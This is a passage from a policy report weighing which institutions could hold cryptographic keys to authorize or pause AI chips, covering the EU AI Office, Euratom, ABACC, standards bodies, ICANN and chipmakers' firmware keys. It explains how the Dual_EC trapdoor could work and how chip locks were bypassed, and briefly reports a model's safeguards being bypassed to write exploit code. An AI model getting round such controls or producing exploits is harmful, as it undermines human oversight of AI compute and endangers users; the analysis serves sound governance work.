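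American pressure is just as hard to measure. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. In 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google, he accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). But the Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on time. Washington would surely have targeted those powers first if it had dictated the changes to the AI Act, because most of the leading developers are American. The law that made the changes also gave the Office sole charge of many AI products whose makers built the underlying model themselves.

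Member states tried to limit the Office. An early draft would have required it to open proceedings whenever it had a reasonable suspicion. The governments' next draft made this optional but widened the Office's right to inspect premises, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act*. Under the final law, when a national authority asks the Office to act on one of those products, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

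This shows that the EU can rewrite the Office's job in about eight months by ordinary legislation, though it doesn't prove that the Office gave way to anyone. That is too easy for a body that might have to keep the world's chips off for a year. The Commission also has a conflict of interest because it negotiates trade for the EU. Officials deciding whether to withhold a signature would work alongside colleagues seeking lower tariffs on European cars.

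| Test | EU AI Office score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 2 | No one state can dismiss its leaders or cut off its money, but it depends on American technology suppliers |
| Competence: keeping a key | 1 | The Office has no record. The Commission ran the system through which countries shared the public keys for COVID-19 certificates |
| Competence: judging AI | 1 | It has technical staff and a right of access, but no published test of a frontier model |
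| Balance | 1 | One region supplies all the members |
| Past conduct | 1 | The Commission has stood up to American threats over Google, but it reversed itself on the AI Act |

The AI Office would be most useful issuing device-specific licences for chips in Europe, because that work resembles what it already does and EU courts would have jurisdiction over the companies affected. It would be a weaker choice as one of Buterin's three global signers, because it would be stopping machines in countries where it has no legal authority.

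### Euratom owns the material it inspects

Europe also has a much older regulator of dangerous technology, Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community). It has the same members as the EU, and the Commission does most of its work. Member states can amend its 1957 founding treaty only unanimously, so its powers are far harder to weaken than the AI Office's.

Article 86 gives the Community ownership of "special fissile materials" such as plutonium and enriched uranium. But Article 87 gives whoever has properly acquired the material an unlimited right to use it, so a power company buys, stores and burns its fuel much as any owner would.

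The inspections have more practical effect. Nuclear operators declare their material and how they intend to use it, and the Commission's inspectors check that they use it as declared. If anyone refuses inspectors access, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. In an emergency, the Commission can issue the order itself and get approval afterwards. A chip-key treaty should copy this procedure, because an institution that signs authorizations every week needs a ruling on access before the next deadline.

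Euratom can punish an operator with a warning, the loss of financial or technical help, up to four months under outside management, or the removal of its nuclear material. In 1990 the Commission put a German fuel company, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, under outside management after it sent nuclear material to the United States without declaring it. The company sued, and the Court upheld the decision in 1993.

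An appeal normally suspends these punishments until the Court rules, but locked chips would stay off during the appeal unless a judge ordered otherwise. That would give the regulator more power and make its mistakes far more damaging.

Euratom is also the best precedent for a nuclear-armed state accepting the same civilian inspections as its neighbours. Euratom can inspect all of France's civilian nuclear material, whereas the IAEA inspects only what France offers. But the treaty exempts material meant for defence, and Buterin wanted a blanket signature to prevent such exemptions. A defence exemption would be harder to police for chips, because a data centre can switch from civilian to military work without moving anything.

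A regional scheme would also have to plan for members leaving. When Britain left Euratom, a clause in the withdrawal agreement was enough to end the Community's ownership of the fissile material there. An agreement couldn't remove the region's public key from chips in the same way, so a departing country's old chips would still need the region's signature. The founders would have to agree in advance on how long the region must go on signing for a former member.

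### Two rivals inspecting each other

Argentina and Brazil began secret uranium enrichment programmes under military rule, and each worried about what the other was doing. After both returned to civilian government, their presidents visited each other's enrichment plants. In 1991 the two countries founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro.

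ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian sites and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. The inspectors mostly work for their own national authorities and join the agency for particular missions. Two members from each country sit on its governing commission, so neither side can outvote the other. The IAEA also inspects, under an agreement with both countries and ABACC.

The arrangement has lasted 35 years and survived a serious dispute about secrecy. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its Resende plant, saying it had to protect the design. The two sides settled on inspections that left parts of the machines hidden. AI developers would make the same argument about their models.

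ABACC's method could most obviously be used inside a key holder. American staff could work at the Chinese signing site and Chinese staff at the American one, and neither site could sign unless staff of both nationalities took part. Each government would know at once if the other tried to sign in secret. But either government could also stop the signing by calling its staff home.

ABACC is weaker evidence about what happens when one rival catches the other cheating. If one country seriously breaks the agreement, the other can suspend or end it. That would be a poor remedy for AI, because the honest side would lose the ability to inspect the other's data centres just when it needed to. Argentina and Brazil had also decided to cooperate before they founded the agency, and neither had a bomb to give up. The United States and China, by contrast, are racing to build the technology they would have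 to inspect.

### Could other regions sign?

Africa, South-East Asia and Latin America have about 2.9 billion people, more than a third of the world's population. A pause or an AI disaster would affect all of them. None of their regional organizations could keep a key today, and all would score 0 for their ability to judge AI.

**The African Union** has 55 member states and adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, but the strategy gives it no power over data centres. Its treaty on cybersecurity and data protection, adopted in 2014, did not get enough ratifications to enter into force until 2023. Outside donors pay for much of its work. In 2018 Le Monde reported that computers in the Union's Chinese-built headquarters had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China and the Union denied it. Whether or not the report was true, a key holder would need a different building. On the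 other hand, the Union has suspended several members after military coups, so it is willing to confront governments in its own region.

**ASEAN**, the association of South-East Asian states, has 11 members and a small secretariat in Jakarta. Its AI guidelines are voluntary. It decides by consensus, and in 2012 its foreign ministers failed for the first time to agree on a joint statement because Cambodia, which was close to China, objected to mentioning disputes in the South China Sea.

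Consensus would have the same flaw here as ITER's unanimity rule. If each of the 11 governments had an independent 90% chance of supporting a justified pause, all 11 would support it only 31% of the time. At least eight would support it 98% of the time, so a rule requiring only eight votes would rarely block it.

**In Latin America**, the best fit on paper is OPANAL, the Mexico City agency that oversees the region's treaty against nuclear weapons. All 33 states of Latin America and the Caribbean belong, and the United States doesn't. But OPANAL has a tiny staff and leaves inspections to the IAEA. ABACC, the nuclear inspection agency run by Brazil and Argentina, has far more technical experience, but it covers only those two countries and would need a new treaty to do anything with chips.

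Regional seats would still improve the balance of a set of signers. Suppose the US, China, the EU and these three regions each held one key under a 4-of-6 rule. The US and the EU, 23 of whose 27 members belong to NATO, could not run or stop the chips without another signer. The three regions together could stop them, because three refusals would be enough. So could anyone able to put enough pressure on three poorly funded secretariats. With a seventh signer and the threshold still at four, stopping the chips would take four refusals.

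A region that holds no key could still vote on whether to pause. Its governments would sit on the council that instructs the signers and decide by a two-thirds majority how to cast the region's vote. That would let Africa vote on a pause years before the African Union had a vault, a second site and a team able to sign every Sunday.

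## Standards bodies and internet governance organizations

Governments run almost every candidate examined so far. In standards bodies and the organizations that coordinate the internet, engineers, companies and universities do much of the work. American and Chinese equipment still follows the same technical rules after years of trade disputes. These bodies therefore look like natural neutral signers. The most obvious candidates are ISO and IEC, which work together on information technology; the engineers' association IEEE; and ICANN, which already keeps the root key for the internet's domain name system.

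### How ISO, IEC and IEEE work

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private associations under Swiss law, based in Geneva. Each has one member per country. The American member of ISO is a private non-profit, and the Chinese member is a government agency. Membership fees and sales of standards pay for most of the central staff, while companies, universities and governments pay the experts who write the drafts.

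An ISO standard usually takes about three years to develop. Experts agree on a working draft, and the national members then comment and vote on later versions. A draft passes the final ballots if two-thirds of the votes from participating countries are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Many national members have no expert on a given subject, so they abstain or approve by default.

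IEEE is a non-profit in New York with members in more than 160 countries, and it earns most of its money from conferences and publications. Individuals or companies, not countries, vote on its standards. For a standard to pass, at least 75% of the voting group must return a ballot, and 75% of those who vote yes or no must approve. A project has four years to finish unless IEEE extends it.

Like the ITU, these bodies mostly leave others to implement their standards. ISO keeps the list of two-letter country codes that ICANN uses for domains such as .fr, which is the closest it comes to running a service. It follows the UN's names for countries to avoid deciding what counts as one. Taiwan sued ISO in Geneva in 2007 over the label "Taiwan, Province of China", and Switzerland's highest court ruled in 2010 that the dispute was not a matter for the civil courts.

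IEEE keeps a register of hardware addresses. Every network adapter has an address that starts with a prefix identifying its maker, and IEEE sells these prefixes to manufacturers. The largest standard block contains 2^24 (about 16.8 million) addresses. But IEEE assigns each block only once, and it can't disable a device by deleting an entry. A manufacturer can usually wait another week for a new block. Neither the register nor the country codes are evidence that the organization behind them could sign by midnight every Sunday.

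### The random number generator with a possible trapdoor

These bodies' record under pressure is more informative. Dual_EC_DRBG was a method for generating random numbers, which computers need to make secret keys. The NSA, a US intelligence agency, contributed it to an American standards committee. ISO published it in 2005 and NIST in June 2006, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*.

The method uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points a computer can add together and multiply by whole numbers. It also keeps a secret number, s, which it changes each time it runs:

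1. It multiplies P by the current secret and turns the resulting point into a new secret, s.
2. It multiplies Q by the new s, drops 16 bits of the result and outputs the rest as a random number.

Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the output to s. But whoever chose the points could have made P by multiplying Q by a secret number, d. They could then take one output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits until they found the point sQ, and multiply it by d. Since d × sQ = sP, they would have the generator's next secret and could predict everything after it. If a key holder's HSM worked this way, someone who knew d and saw a little of its random output might be able to work out its signing key.

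Cryptographers on the American committee raised the possibility of a trapdoor while they were still working on the standard. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, 2014) includes minutes of NIST's explanation to outside experts. NIST had added a way to make new points but still required the original ones in products seeking its certification. It didn't change more because the Defense Department was already using the method and NIST thought a trapdoor unlikely. NIST said that in hindsight it should have asked whether to include a method that could have a trapdoor. More than 50 certified products included the method.

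In September 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had sabotaged the method. The Benton Institute's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* reports that, according to one document, the agency "became the sole editor" of NIST's text. That month, NIST advised people to stop using the method. In December, the responsible ISO/IEC committee issued *A Cautionary Note on the Use of ISO/IEC 18031:2011* (2013), which alerted users to the concerns and announced a review. NIST removed the method from its draft standard in April 2014.

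Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA kept d, but the designer could easily have done so, and the method was also slower and less random than its rivals (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, *Dual EC*, 2015). Threatpost describes a secret $10 million contract over the method between the NSA and the security company RSA, which is another reason for suspicion.

The NSA influenced NIST's standard without needing to threaten anyone. It offered expert help to NIST, a smaller agency that was legally required to consult it, and the result stayed in the standard for more than seven years. The visiting committee told NIST to hire more cryptographers and be ready to reject the NSA's advice. NIST later changed its processes.

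A compromised standard would be as dangerous to a chip scheme as a flaw in a hardware security module model that every signer buys, because either could expose all the signers' keys at once.

### Two ciphers that the NSA wouldn't explain

The NSA's next major proposal, Simon and Speck, met much stronger resistance. These are ciphers, or encryption methods, for small, cheap devices. The NSA published them in 2013, and the United States proposed them to ISO/IEC in autumn 2014. Two members of the NSA's design team became editors of the draft.

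Other experts wanted to know how the NSA had chosen the number of rounds, or times each cipher scrambles the data. Too few rounds make a cipher easier to break. The designers did not explain their choices until 2017, and their critics found almost nothing new about security in the explanation. At a meeting that October, the NSA's editors refused to tell the other experts whether the agency knew of any attacks that outsiders hadn't found. In a separate paper for the committee, the NSA attested that it knew of no way for itself or anyone else to exploit the ciphers.

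| Ballot | For | Against | Share in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65.2% | Just short of two-thirds |
| Later in 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68.2% | Passed the threshold, but serious objections remained |
| Early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 63.6% | Failed |

In April 2018 the working group met in Wuhan. Eight of the 16 countries present voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue and four abstained.

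The ISO experts rejected two NSA ciphers without finding a flaw they could point to. The working group said that the cancellation was not a verdict on the ciphers' security, and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2018), in *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*, doubted that they contained a backdoor. The objectors may therefore have rejected two sound ciphers. That risk is worth accepting for parts of a chip lock, because manufacturers can't replace the circuitry in millions of chips if somebody finds a backdoor later.

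But the ciphers would have passed the threshold again if one country had changed its vote from no to yes in the last ballot. In the first ballot, 26 countries abstained, more than voted either way. Later in 2018, a different ISO/IEC committee published standards that use Simon and Speck to protect radio tags. A government that wanted a weak component in the chip lock could likewise look for a less watchful committee.

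### IEEE's limits on Huawei reviewers

In mid-May 2019 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from selling technology to Huawei and 68 of its affiliates without permission. On 29 May IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers before publication. The next day the China Computer Federation announced that it would suspend cooperation with IEEE's publications division, according to siliconindia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers*.

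José Moura, then IEEE's president, writes in *IEEE President's Column* that the US government clarified the rules on 31 May and that IEEE immediately lifted its limits on Huawei employees in peer review. The South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process* (2019) also mentions a strong backlash among Chinese scientists.

Moura denies that IEEE ever banned Huawei's staff altogether. They could still attend meetings, publish papers and help write standards, and he says the limits were meant only to protect IEEE and its members from legal risk. His account is plausible, since the penalties were severe and the limits were narrow and lasted only days. But he mentions no American order to exclude the reviewers. IEEE excluded them because it was uncertain about the rules, and it remained uncertain until the US government clarified them.

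An American key holder could have the same trouble, depending on what it signs. IEEE resumed peer review because the export controls didn't cover its publishing. The holder would also publish a blanket signature for everyone, so its lawyers could argue that the signature is no more a service to Huawei than a journal article is. That argument would be much harder for a device-specific licence, because the holder would be authorizing a named chip for a company on the sanctions list.

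### ICANN since 2016

ICANN has been a non-profit corporation in California since 1998. The US Commerce Department supervised its most important functions under a contract that ended on 1 October 2016. ICANN now answers to a "multistakeholder" community of companies, engineers, internet users and governments.

Five groups from that community can jointly reject ICANN's budget and remove its directors, and any four of them can dismiss the whole board. Independent arbitrators can also rule on whether ICANN has broken its bylaws. Governments make up only one of the five groups, so no state could remove the chief executive the way the United States removed Bustani from the OPCW. ICANN gets most of its money from fees on domain names rather than from states, although Verisign alone pays roughly a third of the total.

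The best-known test of ICANN's neutrality came on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when ICANN received a letter from Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. He asked it to revoke Russian domains, including .ru, help cancel their security certificates, and shut down root servers in Russia, according to Digital Watch's *Ukraine asks ICANN to cut Russia off from the domain space*. Fedorov argued that Russian propaganda websites had made atrocities possible. Granting his request would have removed about five million domains from the internet, according to Silicon UK.

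On 2 March, ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby (2022), refused Ukraine's request to pull Russian internet domains. He argued that globally agreed policies didn't let ICANN disconnect a country's domains by itself, and that it had no authority to impose sanctions. According to Neylon's *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains* (2022), he also noted that ICANN didn't control the certificates or the root servers. He warned that acting against one country at another's request would permanently damage trust in the system.

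The legal scholar Isabel Lischewski (2022), in *More than Names and Numbers?*, agrees with ICANN's refusal, because cutting Russia off would have left Russians with little except state propaganda. But she thinks neutrality is a weak justification for such a political decision, and that ICANN mostly lacks democratic links to the people affected. She would rather broaden participation in ICANN than give its work to the UN. Some internet engineers and policy experts wanted a more selective response, and on 10 March they proposed lists of Russian military and propaganda sites that network operators could choose to block.

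ICANN gave $1 million for infrastructure in the war zone, according to Domain Incite, so it wasn't entirely detached from the war. Keeping civilians online fits its mission, but Moscow had no reason to see the gift as neutral.

ICANN deserves credit for refusing Ukraine's request, which had strong public sympathy. But Ukraine had no power over ICANN's money or offices, so the refusal shows little about how ICANN would respond to the US government.

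Marby's reasoning is a bigger problem for a chip scheme. He wrote that ICANN was built to keep the internet working and shouldn't use its coordinating role to stop it. That principle suits an organization that runs the domain name system, but not one that holds a key for pausing AI chips. ICANN's staff would probably sign reliably every week, but withholding a signature would go against what ICANN has stood for.

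### American law after American oversight

ICANN remains subject to American courts and sanctions. In its guidance *What legal compliance requirements should an applicant be aware of?*, ICANN says it can't provide most goods or services to residents or governments of sanctioned countries without US government authorization or an exemption. It has obtained licences for some of these customers but doesn't promise to apply for them. It generally won't seek a licence for people and companies that the US government has sanctioned by name.

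An ICANN community group drew attention in 2017 to the tension between running a neutral global resource and complying with one country's sanctions, which can shut out innocent users because of their nationality. Pérez Fernández (2023), in *Restraining ICANN*, examines four ways out:

- ICANN could move to another country.
- The UN or the ITU could oversee it.
- It could develop its own sanctions policy with other internet organizations.
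- Washington could give it partial immunity under a 1945 law on international organizations.

He concludes that none of them is foolproof. The last depends on the government that ICANN would need protection from, and moving would only place ICANN under another country's courts instead of American ones.

California also has influence over ICANN. In 2020 a private investment firm was about to buy the Public Interest Registry, the non-profit that runs .org, for more than $1.1 billion. California's attorney general, who supervises the state's non-profits, wrote to ICANN on 15 April urging it to block the sale, and ICANN's board blocked it on 30 April. The letter may not have been decisive, since many charities had also opposed the sale. But a chip key holder in California could receive a similar letter asking it to restart the chips.

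The courts have given ICANN some protection. Victims of terrorism who had won damages against Iran tried to seize its .ir domain through an American court. ICANN resisted, with support from the US government, and an appeals court ruled in its favour in 2016, largely because a seizure would have harmed other people who relied on the system. A court might protect people who rely on locked chips for the same reason, but ICANN would be far less likely to win against the US government.

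### Trusted because they have little power

The main argument against giving any of these bodies a key is that governments trust them, or at least tolerate them, because they hold so little power. A company can ignore an ISO standard if it accepts losing customers. Even ICANN depends on the twelve independent organizations that run the internet's root servers, which could in principle take their data from another source if ICANN abused its position. The owner of a locked chip couldn't switch to a different signer, so the key would be worth far more to a government than anything these bodies control now.

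These bodies have sometimes resisted pressure, as with Simon and Speck, which counts in their favour. But that dispute was over ciphers for small devices. An intelligence agency that spent more than three years on those would try much harder to influence staff who could stop every AI data centre. ISO and IEEE also rely on outside experts paid by their employers, so a chipmaker or an army could openly place its own people on a committee.

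Holding the keys could damage the work these bodies already do. If ICANN withheld a signature and stopped China's data centres, Beijing would have a strong reason to build a separate domain name system. A chip scheme would have to be extremely valuable to justify that risk, especially when a new organization could do the signing instead.

| Test | ISO/IEC | IEEE | ICANN | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
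| Independence | 2 | 2 | 2 | No state can dismiss the heads or cut off most of the money, but ISO/IEC depend on Swiss courts and the others on American ones |
| Competence: keeping a key | 1 | 1 | 3 | ISO/IEC and IEEE have only related skills. ICANN has kept the root key since 2010, though it signs quarterly |
| Competence: judging AI | 1 | 1 | 0 | ISO/IEC and IEEE write AI standards but don't test frontier models |
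| Balance | 2 | 2 | 2 | Membership is worldwide, but Western members could block ISO votes, Americans are IEEE's largest national group, and North America and Europe could fill most of ICANN's board |
| Past conduct | 1 | 1 | 1 | ISO/IEC accepted one suspect NSA method and refused two others. IEEE has faced little direct pressure. ICANN refused Ukraine but follows US sanctions |

ICANN scores 3 for keeping a key, the only top score for that skill so far. If another body decided when to pause, ICANN would be the most capable signer among the existing organizations, though it would need a site outside the United States. It would also have to change its bylaws, which limit it to coordinating the internet's names and numbers. That change requires a three-quarters vote of the board and the community's approval.

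### Writing the rules and checking the signers

Standards bodies seem much better suited to writing the specification that chips and signers follow than to holding the keys, because a committee can spend three years debating a text without interrupting anyone's computing. Part of the specification already exists in ISO/IEC 19790, which sets security requirements for HSMs and is the basis for NIST's FIPS 140-3.

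Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to adopt a rough interim standard quickly and a permanent one later. They cite Dual_EC as a warning, and want rival countries to justify every design choice to each other in detail. They worry even more about the tamper-proof enclosure, because engineers can't check it with anything like a mathematical proof. The rules should also reject any component whose designers won't explain it, even if nobody has found a flaw.

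Someone also has to check that factories build what the standard describes. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart a random sample of perhaps one device in a thousand. If a factory slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of finding at least one would be about 63% (1 − 0.999^1,000). The chance would be 99% for 5,000 devices but under 10% for 100. Sampling would therefore probably expose an attempt to equip a large secret data centre, but it could easily miss a single compromised device, which might be enough to steal a model.

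Private auditors, not ISO, certify companies against ISO standards, and the company under audit usually chooses and pays them. Key holders shouldn't choose their own auditors, so the scheme would need a common fund to pay auditors and a separate body to appoint them.

Separating standard-setting from verification has some political support. In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards. He pointed to the ITU as a model for technical standards and the IAEA for verification, according to Biometric Update. The same division would make sense for chip keys, because a signer that wrote its own security rules could relax them whenever they became inconvenient.

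At ISO's usual pace, a project that began in January 2027 would finish around the start of 2030, and a dispute like the one over Simon and Speck could delay it well beyond that. The founders should therefore first settle the parts that go into the circuitry, such as the signature method and the number of spare public keys. Rules for ceremonies and audits can follow. ICANN could help with those without holding a key, by lending experienced staff to train the signers and witness their first ceremonies.

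## Chipmakers and industry consortia

A standards body can write rules for signers, but the rules work only if the chips enforce them, and a modern AI chip runs only firmware that its maker has signed. Through an ordinary update, the maker could add an authorization check, change the list of signers or remove the check without anyone else's approval. Unless the founders of a chip-key scheme limit this power, the makers will control authorization even if another institution formally holds the keys.

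### From power-on to a working chip

The details vary between makers and are partly secret, but a current data-centre chip starts up roughly like this:

1. At the factory, the maker puts a small program in the chip's permanent memory. It also records a fingerprint of its public key in fuses, tiny links that nobody can restore after burning them.
2. When the power comes on, a small security processor runs the program, which loads the first piece of firmware and checks the maker's signature on it.
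3. The program compares the firmware's version number with a minimum recorded in the fuses, so that an owner can't go back to an old version with a known flaw.
4. Each piece of firmware checks the next, including those that manage memory and power.
5. The driver, which is software on the host computer, supplies more firmware, and the chip checks that too. If a check fails, the chip won't run the code and usually won't work at all.

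The chip can also report which firmware it is running. It signs the report with a private key unique to that device, and a certificate from the maker confirms that the key is genuine. An outsider checking whether a chip still has its lock therefore relies on the maker for both the firmware and the proof.

From about 2014, Nvidia's newer graphics cards required the company's signature on much more of their firmware. For years, the volunteers behind Nouveau, a free driver for Nvidia cards, couldn't run many of the newer ones at full speed because Nvidia hadn't released signed firmware that would let them.

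### What the maker's key means for other signers

Suppose the authorization check is in ordinary firmware, and three international bodies pause the world's chips by withholding their signatures. The maker can end the pause by signing an update without the check, which owners will gladly install. If a government has a 10% chance of swaying each signer, as assumed earlier, it has a 0.1% chance of getting all three signatures. If it also has a 10% chance of pressuring the maker into signing the update, its overall chance of restarting the chips is about 10.1%, so requiring three signers adds almost no protection.

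Adding a check to chips already in use is harder because their owners can decline the update. The maker could still pressure them to install it by making new software require the new firmware.

One remedy, which Petrie proposes, is to build the check into the circuitry so that firmware cannot bypass it. This protects existing chips, but the maker still designs the next generation. Another is to build chips that accept new firmware only if both the maker and outside bodies sign it, much as flexHEG's approvers would. Those bodies would need engineers who can read the source code and confirm that it produces exactly the firmware they are signing. They would also have to work quickly, since every urgent security fix would wait for their signatures.

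Either remedy has to cover every large maker. AMD, Google, Amazon and China's Huawei also design AI chips, and a buyer who dislikes the lock will look for a maker that doesn't use it.

### Nvidia has already tried a lock

In February 2021 Nvidia released a graphics card, the RTX 3060, that detected when its owner was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halved its mining speed. Nvidia wanted to keep the cards available for gamers. It said the driver, the chip and the firmware checked one another to stop anyone removing the limit. The following month Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit. By May 2022 the mining company NiceHash was offering software that bypassed the limit on later cards too.

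In February 2022 a group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia, stole employees' passwords and company data, and threatened to publish more unless Nvidia removed the mining limit. The leaked files included two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates with their private keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and criminals soon used them to make malware look like Nvidia software.

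The stolen keys were for Windows programs, so they didn't let anyone sign firmware for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia may well protect its firmware keys much better. Still, like the later theft from Microsoft, the case shows that an expired key can remain useful to a thief. It also shows that even a minor restriction on how owners use their hardware can provoke extortion. A lock that could stop every AI data centre would attract much more capable attackers.

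### Nvidia's view of kill switches

Reuters reported in 2025 that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, wanted US regulators to require chips that report their location and won't start without a proper export licence. Foster said that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed.

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). No public evidence shows that the H20 had a remote off-switch. But the suspicion was reasonable, since Kratsios, the White House science adviser, confirmed days later that Washington was discussing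 changes to chips for better location tracking (Taipei Times, 2025).

Nvidia answered in both English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company says its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It argues that a built-in switch would help hackers and damage trust in American technology, and compares the idea to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

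One historical example is the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption chip designed so that the US government could recover users' keys. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could forge the data the government needed for this and still use the encryption. Owners of locked AI chips would have a much stronger reason to look for such a flaw.

Nvidia's objection to secret backdoors doesn't apply to a lock that every buyer knows about, with a published design and several signers. Its objection to single points of failure is stronger, because one error in the lock could disable chips in hospitals as well as in AI laboratories. But Nvidia's own firmware key is also a single point of failure. Nvidia's statement that its chips have no kill switch can be true even though Nvidia could add one later.

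### From optional to compulsory in a year

Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (December 2025) reported that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Such a check can work by timing how long the chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known location. The chip signs its answer so that another machine can't impersonate it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so if the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its message, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 km away.

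Nvidia presented its monitoring service, now called Fleet Intelligence, as optional. Customers would install it themselves, and it could read data from the chips but not change how they worked. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed compulsory tracking in March 2026, calling the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview, reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

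On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the US, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool already monitored more than 100,000 chips. That is a small part of the millions Nvidia has sold. The company hasn't said what happens to customers who don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

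The announcement came during a crisis at Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on 12 November after reports about his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer under US criminal investigation over alleged chip smuggling to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export laws, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The board reinstated Huang 11 days later, and Eastland writes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that President Trump helped engineer his return. If so, Trump may find it easy to ask Huang for a favour, such as a signature.

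### What Congress is likely to require

The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors, was not yet law in early December 2026. A House committee had approved it 42 to 0 in March, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. Eastland reports that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chip exports. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law.

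The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track or inventory advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) describes the options in the House version as on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. The office expects the department to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees. None of these options would let anyone switch off a chip, so smuggled chips would keep working even if inspectors learned about them.

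Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill requiring a licence to operate an advanced chip. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae. This closely resembles the device-specific licence described earlier. If a US agency issued the licences, the American government would be the first key holder, with power over Nvidia's chips in every country that buys them. Anyone setting up a later international scheme would then have to persuade Washington to share that power.

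### How one government got two models switched off

Export controls can take effect quickly. In June 2026, days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put both under export controls, and the company disabled them overnight for all users.

The government was worried about a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's account in TechCentral, researchers at Amazon had asked the model to read some software and fix its flaws. The model found vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic disputed how serious this was, showing that less capable rival models could do the same. It restored access after 18 days and complained that the negotiations had followed no rules or protocol.

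The R Street Institute, an American think tank, warned that the order had become "a standing policy tool" against any company that becomes inconvenient. Biometric Update notes that the episode raised questions about the evidence for the restriction and how anyone could review it. The government's concern was serious because a model that writes working attacks can do harm within hours. But a procedure fast enough for an emergency can also let a mistaken order take effect quickly, and Anthropic had no way to contest the evidence before the models were turned off.

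A firmware update or authorization sent to a foreign customer may also count as an export, so the Commerce Department could probably stop a chipmaker from sending one. The government's legal power to force a chipmaker to sign something is less certain. In February 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write and sign software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, arguing that the order was unlawful and would endanger other users. The FBI withdrew its request about six weeks later after finding another way into the phone, so the courts never settled the question.

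Apple's refusal is the best evidence that a manufacturer can resist its own government's demand for a signature. But the case concerned one phone, and Apple could present itself as protecting its customers. A chipmaker that kept its customers' data centres switched off would have both the government and those customers against it.

### Sharing the design

If no single company should hold the authorization keys, an industry group might. The Trusted Computing Group, founded in 2003 by companies including Intel, Microsoft and IBM, wrote the standard for the TPM, a small security component in most new PCs. A TPM stores cryptographic keys and records what software started the computer. It doesn't authorize the computer to run, though some critics feared at first that the technology would let companies control what owners did with their machines.

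In 2021, Microsoft made the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) standard effectively mandatory for new Windows PCs by requiring a recent TPM for Windows 11. China developed its own equivalent, the Trusted Cryptography Module, so the designers of a global chip scheme should expect at least two lock designs that have to accept the same authorization.

TPMs also show how long a flaw can survive in a sealed component. In 2017 researchers announced that security chips from the German company Infineon, including TPMs, had been generating weak keys for about five years. Some of those chips had passed official security certification. Estonia, which used Infineon's chips in its identity cards, had to suspend the certificates of about 760,000 cards.

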